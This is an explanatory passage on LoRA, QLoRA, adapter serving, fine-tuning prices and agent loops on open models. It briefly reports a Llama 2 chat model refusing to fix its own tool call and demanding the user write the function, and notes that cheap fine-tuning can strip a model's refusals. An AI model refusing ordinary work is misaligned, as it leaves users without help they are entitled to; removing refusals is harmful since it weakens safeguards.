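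The smaller LoRA trained less than 0.003% of the model's weights. On WikiSQL, the difference between its score and that of full fine-tuning was within the variation between runs, which is about half a point. It led by two points on MultiNLI, but the full fine-tuning run there was probably not as good as it could have been. Hu and colleagues also beat that run by 1.5 points when they trained only the bias terms, the constants that some layers add to their output. The table is therefore better evidence that LoRA works than that it outperforms full fine-tuning, and later experiments have shown when it does worse.

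Low-rank adaptation cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, which is the size of the model's weights at 16 bits. A saved adapter took 35 MB, so a company with a hundred customised versions would need about 354 GB of storage for one base model and a hundred adapters, against 35 TB for a hundred full copies. Training was also faster, at 43.1 tokens a second per processor instead of 32.5, or about a quarter less time per token.

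### Why such a small change can be enough

Pretraining has already taught the model most of what a new task requires, so fine-tuning may only have to redirect it. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) trained only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection spread across all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. The model reached 90% of its full fine-tuning score on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer trained numbers.

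That result does not quite establish the assumption behind LoRA, because randomly projecting 200 numbers onto all the entries of the matrices can still produce a full-rank change in each one. Hu and colleagues took the result as inspiration and tested rank directly. They adapted two matrices in the attention part of each layer: the query matrix, which helps determine which earlier tokens the current one draws on, and the value matrix, which helps determine what it takes from them. GPT-3's accuracy on WikiSQL was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.8% at rank 8 and 73.5% at rank 64. When they adapted only the query matrices, rank 1 was too low, giving 68.8% accuracy compared with 70.5% at rank 4.

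They then looked inside the adapters. Adapters that they had trained at rank 8 and at rank 64 shared their most important direction but overlapped little in the others, so most of the extra directions at rank 64 were probably noise. They also compared the change to one query matrix with the matrix itself. Here the size of a matrix means its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

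- the original query matrix had size 61.95, and the rank-4 change had size 6.91;
- the part of the original that lay in the directions of the change had size 0.32;
- for random directions that figure would have been 0.02, and for the original's own four strongest directions 21.67.

The change was therefore about 21 times as large as the original matrix's effect in those directions. The original matrix made little use of these directions, but they were not random. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens abilities the model already has in a weak form. It also suggests where low rank should fail. Hu and colleagues give the example of a task in a language absent from pretraining, where they expect that retraining the whole model could beat a low-rank adapter.

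### A worked example on Llama 2 7B

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and the query and value matrices in each measure 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix trains $4096^2$, or about 16.8 million, weights. With LoRA at rank 8, it takes

$$8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536.$$

Adapting two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers requires training 4,194,304 weights, equivalent to 0.06% of the number in the model. At 16 bits each, they take up about 8 MB, compared with 13.5 GB for the model. Someone who already has Llama 2 can download a new specialisation in seconds.

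Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, partly for simplicity. Practitioners have since moved to adapting every matrix, including the feed-forward ones, which hold most of the weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, Schulman and colleagues found that an adapter on the feed-forward matrices did better than one on the attention matrices when each had roughly 250 million trained weights. For Llama 2 7B, a rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer has 20 million weights and takes up 40 MB.

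During training, the frozen weights need no gradients, no 32-bit copies and no running averages. Only the adapter does, and at 16 bytes for each of its 4.2 million weights that comes to 67 MB. Nearly all the memory that remains goes on holding the frozen model, which is why the next saving had to come from storing it in fewer bits:

| Llama 2 7B, activations excluded | Frozen weights | Adapter or trained weights, with gradients and optimizer state | Total |
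|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 108 GB | 108 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 13.5 GB | 0.07 GB | 13.6 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 3.4 GB | 0.07 GB | 3.5 GB |

LoRA saves much less computation than memory. For a square matrix with $N$ rows, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about $N^2$ steps per token: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the gradient back to the layer before, and one to find the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips only the last. It adds about $6Nr$ steps for $A$ and $B$, so its share of the full cost is

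$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}.$$

With $N = 4096$ and $r = 8$, LoRA takes 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning for each pass over the data, partly because gradients still have to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the adapters in the early layers. A developer who switches to LoRA needs far fewer GPUs but saves only about a third of the computation per pass.

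### QLoRA: fine-tuning on top of a 4-bit model

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of values, which has 16 members if 4 bits are used. A simple method divides a group of weights by the largest absolute value among them, so that they all lie between −1 and 1, then rounds each to the nearest of 16 levels. The software stores the divisor as the group's scaling constant. To use the weights again, it looks up each level and multiplies it by that constant.

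Before 2023, people ran such compressed models but did not train them. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and with only 16 levels, rounding would erase nearly all of them. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by combining quantization with LoRA. The 4-bit weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the adapter, which is kept at 16 bits. The software expands each 4-bit matrix to 16 bits when it needs to multiply by it, and gradients pass back through the expanded weights to the adapter.

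Dettmers and colleagues made three additions to keep the model accurate and within memory. The first is a better choice of levels, called 4-bit NormalFloat or NF4. The weights of a trained model cluster around zero in roughly a normal distribution, so evenly spaced levels would leave those near the ends almost unused. NF4 instead divides the normal curve into slices of equal probability and places a level in each. It has seven negative levels, eight positive ones and an exact zero. Neighbouring levels are about 0.08 apart near zero and almost 0.3 apart at the ends. If the largest weight in a group is 0.2, a weight of 0.05 is divided by 0.2 to give 0.25, rounds to the level at 0.246 and comes back as 0.049. In tests across several model families, NF4 gave better results than ordinary 4-bit integers or 4-bit floating-point numbers.

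A single very large weight in a group would squeeze all the others into a few levels around zero. To limit the damage, Dettmers and colleagues use small groups of 64 weights. But each group then needs its own 32-bit scaling constant, which adds $32/64 = 0.5$ bits per weight, an eighth on top of the 4 bits. Their second addition, double quantization, compresses the constants too. It stores each in 8 bits and gives every 256 of them one shared 32-bit constant, so the extra cost falls to

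$$\frac{8}{64} + \frac{32}{64 \times 256} \approx 0.127 \text{ bits per weight.}$$

For a 65-billion-parameter model that saves about 3 GB.

The third addition, paged optimizers, handles brief peaks in memory use. A batch with a very long text can need more memory than the GPU has, which would normally stop the run. Paging moves the optimizer's running averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back when the optimizer needs them.

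Together these let Dettmers and colleagues fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. They estimate that full 16-bit fine-tuning would take more than 780 GB. That is 12 bytes per weight, less than the 16 bytes assumed above. At 4.127 bits per weight, the frozen model takes about 34 GB, which leaves about 14 GB for everything else. Their chatbot Guanaco took 24 hours to train this way. With GPT-4 as judge, it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of test prompts, although Dettmers and colleagues warn that such chatbot benchmarks are not trustworthy.

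Measured memory use is higher than the ideal figures. Dettmers and colleagues report about 5 GB for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in 4-bit form, not 3.4 GB, probably in part because their method compresses only the model's large matrices. When they trained on one text at a time, an adapter 0.2% of the model's size took 26 MB, while the gradients of its inputs took 567 MB, or 18 MB per text with recomputation. A smaller adapter would have saved them very little memory, so they instead used the available memory to put adapters on every layer, which they found necessary for good results.

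Merging is more complicated after QLoRA because the sum of a 4-bit matrix and an adapter can rarely be represented exactly with the 16 levels available in 4 bits. The developer has to save the merged model at higher precision, round it to 4 bits again and lose some accuracy, or keep the adapter separate.

The method is still in use. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it to fine-tune a model from the French company Mistral to predict what proteins do from their sequences, and reports that it lets models with billions of parameters be fine-tuned on a single commodity GPU.

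### Many adapters on one base

If a company's fifty fine-tuned models are adapters to the same base model, it can serve them all from one copy of the base instead of running fifty copies, each on its own GPU and mostly idle. The server does most of the computation, $Wx$, in a single batch for requests to different adapters, then adds each request's own $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. Hu and colleagues had noted that merging adapters into the base makes such batching awkward, because a merged matrix can serve only one task at a time. Later software therefore keeps the adapters separate and uses specialised GPU code for the small multiplications.

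Predibase showed this publicly with *LoRA Land* (2024), a web application that served 25 fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to thousands of users from one A100 GPU. Twenty-five separate copies at 16 bits would have needed about 360 GB of memory. The LoRA Land server loads an adapter only when a request needs it, and moves unused adapters to CPU memory or disk. *S-LoRA* (2023) had already described a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine.

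Adapters in commercial use can be much larger than the 8 MB of the Llama example. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025), which draws on practice at a cloud provider, puts the usual size at around 1% of the model. In its example, each adapter is 2 GB, so five hundred fill a terabyte, and the provider spreads them over a cluster of servers. On Llama 2 7B, an adapter on every matrix reaches 1% of the model's size at about rank 27. Putting adapters of very different ranks on the same server also complicates serving.

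### What fine-tuning costs in 2026

Several companies sell training by the token, so customers don't need to own a GPU. The customer sends examples, or a program that controls each training step, and the company runs the training on shared machines. Thinking Machines opened its service, Tinker, to everyone in December 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker then added Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, to the models it could train.

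Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives current rates for LoRA training. As an example, take 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and three passes over them, which makes 15 million tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 | $7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $62 |
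| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | $4.84 | $73 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $480 |

Kimi K2.6 has 37 times as many parameters as the Qwen model above it but costs only 18% more to train, because Thinking Machines charges for models with divided feed-forward layers by the parameters they use on each token. K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, costs much more, partly because the company offers it only in a version that handles about 256,000 tokens at once. For K2.6, increasing the text length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens more than triples the training price, to $15.40.

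Small fine-tuning jobs can cost less than a host's minimum charge. Together AI, another hosting company, bills by the token, with a $4 minimum on most models. Low prices help everyone who wants to change a model, including people who want to remove its refusals.

Reinforcement learning costs more than the training tokens alone, because the model also has to generate many attempts to learn from. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* gives $65 as the full price of a small run on Kimi K3, with about 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens. Fireworks AI now charges $32.55 per million tokens for training K3, which puts the training tokens at $28. Most of the rest presumably pays for generating the attempts. The demonstration task was a number puzzle in which K3 had to combine 45, 14 and 39 to reach 20, and the model came close to a perfect score within about ten steps. Because the vendor chose the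 example and the task is easy, it is a better guide to the price of a run than to the results $65 would buy on a hard task.

Running a fine-tuned model often costs more than training it. Fireworks AI charges $8 an hour, or $192 a day, for one H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. At that rate, running the small Qwen model for an hour would cost more than the $7 spent on fine-tuning it. Customers can reduce this cost by letting idle machines shut down, or by running their adapters on a base model shared with other people.

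Users can also download the adapter and run it themselves. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes training on Together AI's machines and then running the adapter on a local cluster. This keeps later use private, although the company still receives the training examples. It also protects users if the service drops a model. Thinking Machines retired six Llama models from Tinker on 12 June 2026 and now lists none, but anyone who has both the base weights and an adapter can keep running the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

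### Why the largest models are still expensive to adapt

The number of parameters used per token reflects how much computation a model needs, but not how much memory. K3 runs only a few of its experts for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. LoRA doesn't reduce this requirement because it reduces only the number of parameters the developer trains.

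The B300, a newer Nvidia chip, has 288 GB of memory, and Fireworks AI rents it out at $15 an hour. Counting only the weights and the training state, a model with a trillion parameters needs at least this many:

| One trillion parameters | Memory | B300 GPUs | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per weight | 16 TB | 56 | $840 |
| LoRA, frozen weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 7 | $105 |
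| LoRA, frozen weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 2 | $30 |

Real runs need more than this, to hold activations and the adapter and to finish in reasonable time. Even the last row is far beyond a consumer machine. Full fine-tuning of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take about 45 TB and 156 of these GPUs, at $2,340 an hour. Quantization would save much less memory for K3 than it did for LLaMA, because Moonshot has already compressed the weights. The 1.56 TB download works out at about 4.5 bits per weight, and the weights alone still need six B300s.

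Adapters for such models can also be large. Schulman and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each expert, dividing the total rank by the number of experts in use. K3 uses 16 experts at a time, so a total rank of 16 gives each expert matrix one row-and-column pair, the minimum. Each pair has 3,584 + 3,072 = 6,656 weights, and K3 has about 247,000 expert matrices, so the adapter has about 1.65 billion weights, or 3.3 GB at 16 bits. Fireworks AI describes LoRA adapters as taking up only megabytes, but a K3 adapter can be that small only if it skips most of the experts or shares matrices between them.

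A $65 run on K3 is possible because many customers share one copy of the frozen weights during training, as they can when running the finished models. In full fine-tuning, each customer changes every weight and so needs a separate copy. A K3 adapter works only with K3, so its owner must either rent several of the largest GPUs or find a company that already runs K3 and accepts other people's adapters.

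## What fine-tuning can and cannot change

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has, change its style or habits, or teach it new knowledge or skills. A base model that responds to a sum with more sums may well be able to add, and training it on a few question-and-answer pairs may be enough to make it give the answer. Similar training can make its answers shorter or more polite. But changing the format of its answers won't help it name the winner of an election held after its training data ends. Anyone adapting a model needs to know which kind of change they want, because new knowledge usually costs far more to add than a new habit.

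### LIMA's thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known argument that fine-tuning mostly changes style. The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 new prompts, crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples.

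Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people, a view they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their safety results show that a model can learn a behavior from a few examples without performing it reliably. They fine-tuned their model, LIMA, on a thousand examples, thirteen of which demonstrated declining all or part of a harmful request. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

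A preference test can also favor a well-presented wrong answer over a good one. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the math copy 0.24%.

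Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by error type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant for each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor. This is good evidence that a model can benefit from more than a small dataset, but weaker evidence that it learned to reason during fine-tuning, because extra examples could also improve accuracy by making an existing ability more reliable.

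Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the question measurable by asking how much information one has to add to a model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \ge \delta\}.$$

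The program $P$ may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base version of Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the base models in the study scored above 29.6% without help. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. The same methods brought a 7-billion-parameter Olmo with random weights to 1.1% at best, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

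So pretraining supplies most of what the model needs, and a small addition can make much of it usable. The remaining gains can be hard to get, though. The base version of another model, SmolLM3, levelled off at 58.4% with a program of about 6 gigabytes, while the version its developer trained further reached 82.8%. That further training included GSM8K's practice problems, which probably explains some of the difference.

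### Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new

Developers now train models to reason by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct final answers. Researchers can test whether this adds an ability by giving the original model many attempts at the problems that only the trained one seems to solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and was right on 23.5% of single attempts.

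*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. With a looser limit, the trained models gained mainly by being right more often on problems that the originals could sometimes solve. Problems that the original got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. All 20 models started from ones that already reasoned at length, so the results may not apply to training from a plain base model.

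The training algorithm itself favours abilities that are already there. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt $i$ the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal their mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

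*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving sub-tasks the model can already do and combining them. This is plausible because gains on individual steps compound. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The ability is new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Long training may also add more than short training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

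Bringing out an ability and teaching one therefore differ partly in degree. Someone with a small budget mainly needs to know whether the model already succeeds occasionally.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but their tasks were fairly easy. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on harder tasks in programming and mathematics. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. Others used question-and-answer sets of 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, repeated up to 16 times. They applied LoRA to every matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

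The task scores below are for HumanEval (short programs) or GSM8K. The general score averages three tests of common sense and school science, and measures how much the model has forgotten. It does not always come from the same point in training as the task score.

| Training data | Task score, full | Task score, LoRA at rank 256 | General score, full | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
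| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

LoRA fell clearly behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. When trained on question-and-answer pairs, it could keep up, but for code it needed rank 256 to do so. Rank 16 scored 35.8 and rank 64 scored 41.7. LoRA preserved far more general ability than full fine-tuning after training on code, and slightly more after training on mathematics.

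In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on typical fine-tuning datasets. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over the data, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512, and measured loss instead of test scores. High-rank adapters followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first but then learned more slowly, and this slowdown began earlier at lower ranks.

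The two sets of results mostly agree once the amount of data is compared with the size of the adapter. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. On Llama 2 7B, a rank-256 adapter on every matrix has about 640 million weights, so it can store about 1.3 billion bits. That is ample for 73 million tokens of programming questions, but 20 billion tokens of code contain about fifteen times as much information as it can store. The estimate is rough, since by the same count a rank-64 adapter should also have had room for the programming questions, and it still fell eight points short.

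The choice of matrices and the learning rate also matter, but Biderman and colleagues adapted every matrix and tuned the learning rate, so the gaps they found need another explanation. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA's performance sometimes suffers more than full fine-tuning's when each training step uses a large batch of examples, and that raising the rank does not help.

Fine-tuning methods that produce equal scores can still change a model in different ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues broke weight matrices into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, the researchers shrank the strongest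 intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the intruders were a cause of the forgetting.

LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both did equally well on the new task, but high learning rates or training on one task after another could reverse this. When the team trained the small model RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next, LoRA forgot the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. A developer with several tasks should therefore keep a separate adapter for each. Even with a single task, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA substantially reduced general ability, and recovered about four points by penalising departures from the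 original model.

### Reinforcement learning with thirteen trained numbers

Reinforcement learning needs much less room in the adapter, because the only feedback from a long attempt is whether the answer was right, which is about one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million weights matched full fine-tuning.

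Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the strongest directions of each original weight matrix, combines them through fixed random matrices, and trains only a few multipliers that many layers share. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training reached 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training 84%.

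Thirteen numbers are too few to store the methods needed for arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. In another set-up that Morris and colleagues report, the same untrained model scored 88% on GSM8K, which suggests that the prompt and answer format account for much of the difference. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning. Llama models improved less, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

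*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why small changes to a model can have large effects. Given the same text, models trained by reinforcement learning and their base models differed in their top choice of next token at only 1 to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was usually among the base model's top few. Substituting the trained model's choices at these positions as the base model generated text reproduced the trained model's score exactly, but this was inevitable because it amounts to running the trained model. In a better test, a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems to imitate the trained model matched that model's accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

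### Prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning or distillation

A heat pump repair company that wants an assistant for its technicians should start with prompting, which means putting instructions and perhaps a few examples into the text the model receives. A paragraph of instructions may be enough to get short answers with the safety steps first, and anyone can edit it in a minute.

The model will have no information about the company's newest manuals or prices, so the company should use retrieval for these. Software searches the company's documents for each question and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. When a price changes, someone updates the document instead of retraining the model. Technicians can also check the source. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for company documents, and warns that if the search finds the wrong passage,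 the model will accurately quote that passage.

Fine-tuning is a poor substitute for putting new facts in the prompt. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises evidence that fine-tuned models learn new facts slowly, may start inventing others, and can learn that "A is B" without learning that "B is A". Raghavendra and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data. They first trained the model to answer questions in several steps, then asked it questions that required combining an event with another fact. The model scored 55% after further fine-tuning on the events, and 71% when the event was in the prompt instead. The prompt always contained the right event, which a real search would not always find. Without the initial training, the model scored only 34% with the event in the prompt.

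The company should fine-tune when it needs a model to behave consistently in a way that is hard to describe. For example, it may have thousands of old job notes that experienced staff have sorted into the company's own fault categories. A model trained on these notes can learn distinctions that nobody has written down, and the prompt can stay short.

Distillation makes sense if a large model already does the job well but costs too much, or if technicians can't reach it because they work in basements without a signal. If the large model's licence allows it, the company can fine-tune a small model on the large one's answers, as Stanford did for Alpaca. The small model may also pick up the large one's mistakes. Distillation can teach a model solutions it would not have found itself, which reinforcement learning on its own attempts cannot do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based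 LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that distillation from a stronger teacher widens the range of problems a model can solve.

### What a small budget can buy

A third party can change a model's tone, format or habits, including its tendency to refuse requests, for a few dollars to a few hundred. Fine-tuning can also make a model reliable at a narrow task it already does some of the time, especially if software can check the answers. Starting from a chat model instead of a base model saves the most money, because the developer has already paid for the training that makes the model's abilities easy to use.

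Teaching a model a whole field is a bigger job. Thinking Machines charges $0.44 per million tokens to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so one pass over 20 billion tokens would cost $8,800. Many companies could afford that, but the price is for LoRA training, which did worst on datasets of that size, and full fine-tuning would cost more. Training on the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would cost $6.6 million at the same rate, for a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the buyer would still have to collect the text.

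## Building agents on open models

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or running a command. Ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. The heat pump company from the previous section would have an agent if its assistant could look up parts and order them itself. A wrong answer from a chatbot may waste a minute of a technician's time, but an agent can act on its mistake and base later steps on it.

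An agent framework is the software around the model that stores the instructions and history, runs the tools and stops the agent after a set number of steps. Either the model or the framework can be open while the other is closed. AutoGPT, an open-source framework from 2023, ran on OpenAI's closed models, and a company can run an open model inside private software. Swapping models is often easy because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format. In Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), connecting a small Meta model to the OpenClaw framework takes a short configuration file with the server's address, a key and the model's name. The agent may still perform worse after a swap because instructions tuned for one model can work poorly with another.

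### The loop, step by step

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out the pattern that many later agents follow. At step $t$ the model receives the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, such as the task or a tool's result, and each $a$ is an action the model took. ReAct also lets the model write "thoughts" between actions. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the context, so later steps can use it.

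In a typical framework today, one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The framework sends the model its instructions, the task, the history and a description of each tool, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a structured tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs in a fixed format.
3. The framework checks the call and runs the tool.
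4. The framework adds the result or error message to the history and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. Suppose a technician asks the heat pump company's agent where to collect a fan motor for an HX-40 pump:

| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_part(model="HX-40", part="fan motor")` | FM-2207 |
| 2 | `check_stock(part_number="fan motor", depot="Leeds")` | Error: part number must look like AB-1234 |
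| 3 | `check_stock(part_number="FM-2207", depot="Leeds")` | 0 |
| 4 | `check_stock(part_number="FM-2207", depot="York")` | 3 |

The agent then tells the technician to go to York. Its second call failed because the model gave the part's name where the tool expected a number. The framework returned the error like any other result, so the model could read it and correct the call. Not every model corrects its mistakes. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows the largest Llama 2 chat model responding to a similar error by refusing to fix its call and demanding that the user write the function. A failure without an error message is more dangerous. If the stock tool had accepted "fan motor" and returned zero for every depot, the agent would have reported that the part was unavailable.

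The model's input also includes the whole history at every step. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds 500, the input grows from 2,000 tokens at the first step to 11,500 at the twentieth, for a total of 135,000 over all twenty steps. Hosts reduce the computation by saving the intermediate vectors for text the model has already processed.

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on PaLM, a closed Google model with 540 billion parameters, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase within a page, or give its answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly. The same loop without thoughts scored 25.7%, but reasoning without tools scored 29.4%. ReAct did better at checking factual claims, scoring 60.9% compared with 56.3% for reasoning without tools.

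The loop also changed the kind of mistake the model made. Yao and colleagues sorted failed HotpotQA answers by hand and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. In 47% of ReAct's failures, the model reasoned badly, sometimes by repeating the same action. Another 23% came after searches that returned nothing useful.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain ReAct's results. In a simulated household game, performance depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and changes as small as using synonyms could lower it. This is a serious objection to teaching an agent with a few examples, but it applies less to models trained on many agent transcripts, which can run the loop with no examples in the prompt.

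### How small errors compound

If a model gets each of a task's $n$ steps right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is $p^n$. For twenty steps at 95% each, this gives the 36% mentioned earlier. A 90% chance of success over the same twenty steps would require about 99.5% per step.

Recovery helps a great deal. If the agent notices and repairs a share $q$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

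$$\big(1-(1-p)(1-q)\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.8$, all twenty steps succeed 82% of the time. Builders therefore add checks wherever software can test a result. For example, Hugging Face wrote instructions for Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open model, to set up a compressed copy of itself on the user's machine. The model must send the new server a test request and report success only if the test passes.

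An agent's errors are seldom independent. It may make no mistakes on an easy task and get everything wrong after misreading a hard one. When errors cluster like this, more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts from the average error rate. But one bad result can also cause others, as when a ReAct agent repeats its actions.

### Llama 2 against GPT-4 in 2023

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a computer's command line, a database, an online shop and a simulated household. Its scores are scaled so that the average model gets 1 in each environment. GPT-4 scored 4.01 overall and GPT-3.5 scored 2.32. The Llama 2 chat models scored 0.78, 0.77 and 0.34, from largest to smallest. GPT-4 completed 78% of the household tasks, and the largest Llama 2 model completed 2%.

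Across all the models, many attempts ended before the model's reasoning was tested. In the database environment, which allowed no retry after a formatting error, 53% of attempts ended because the model used the wrong output format. In the household environment, 64% ended because the model chose an action that did not exist. In other environments, models mostly ran out of turns or repeated themselves.

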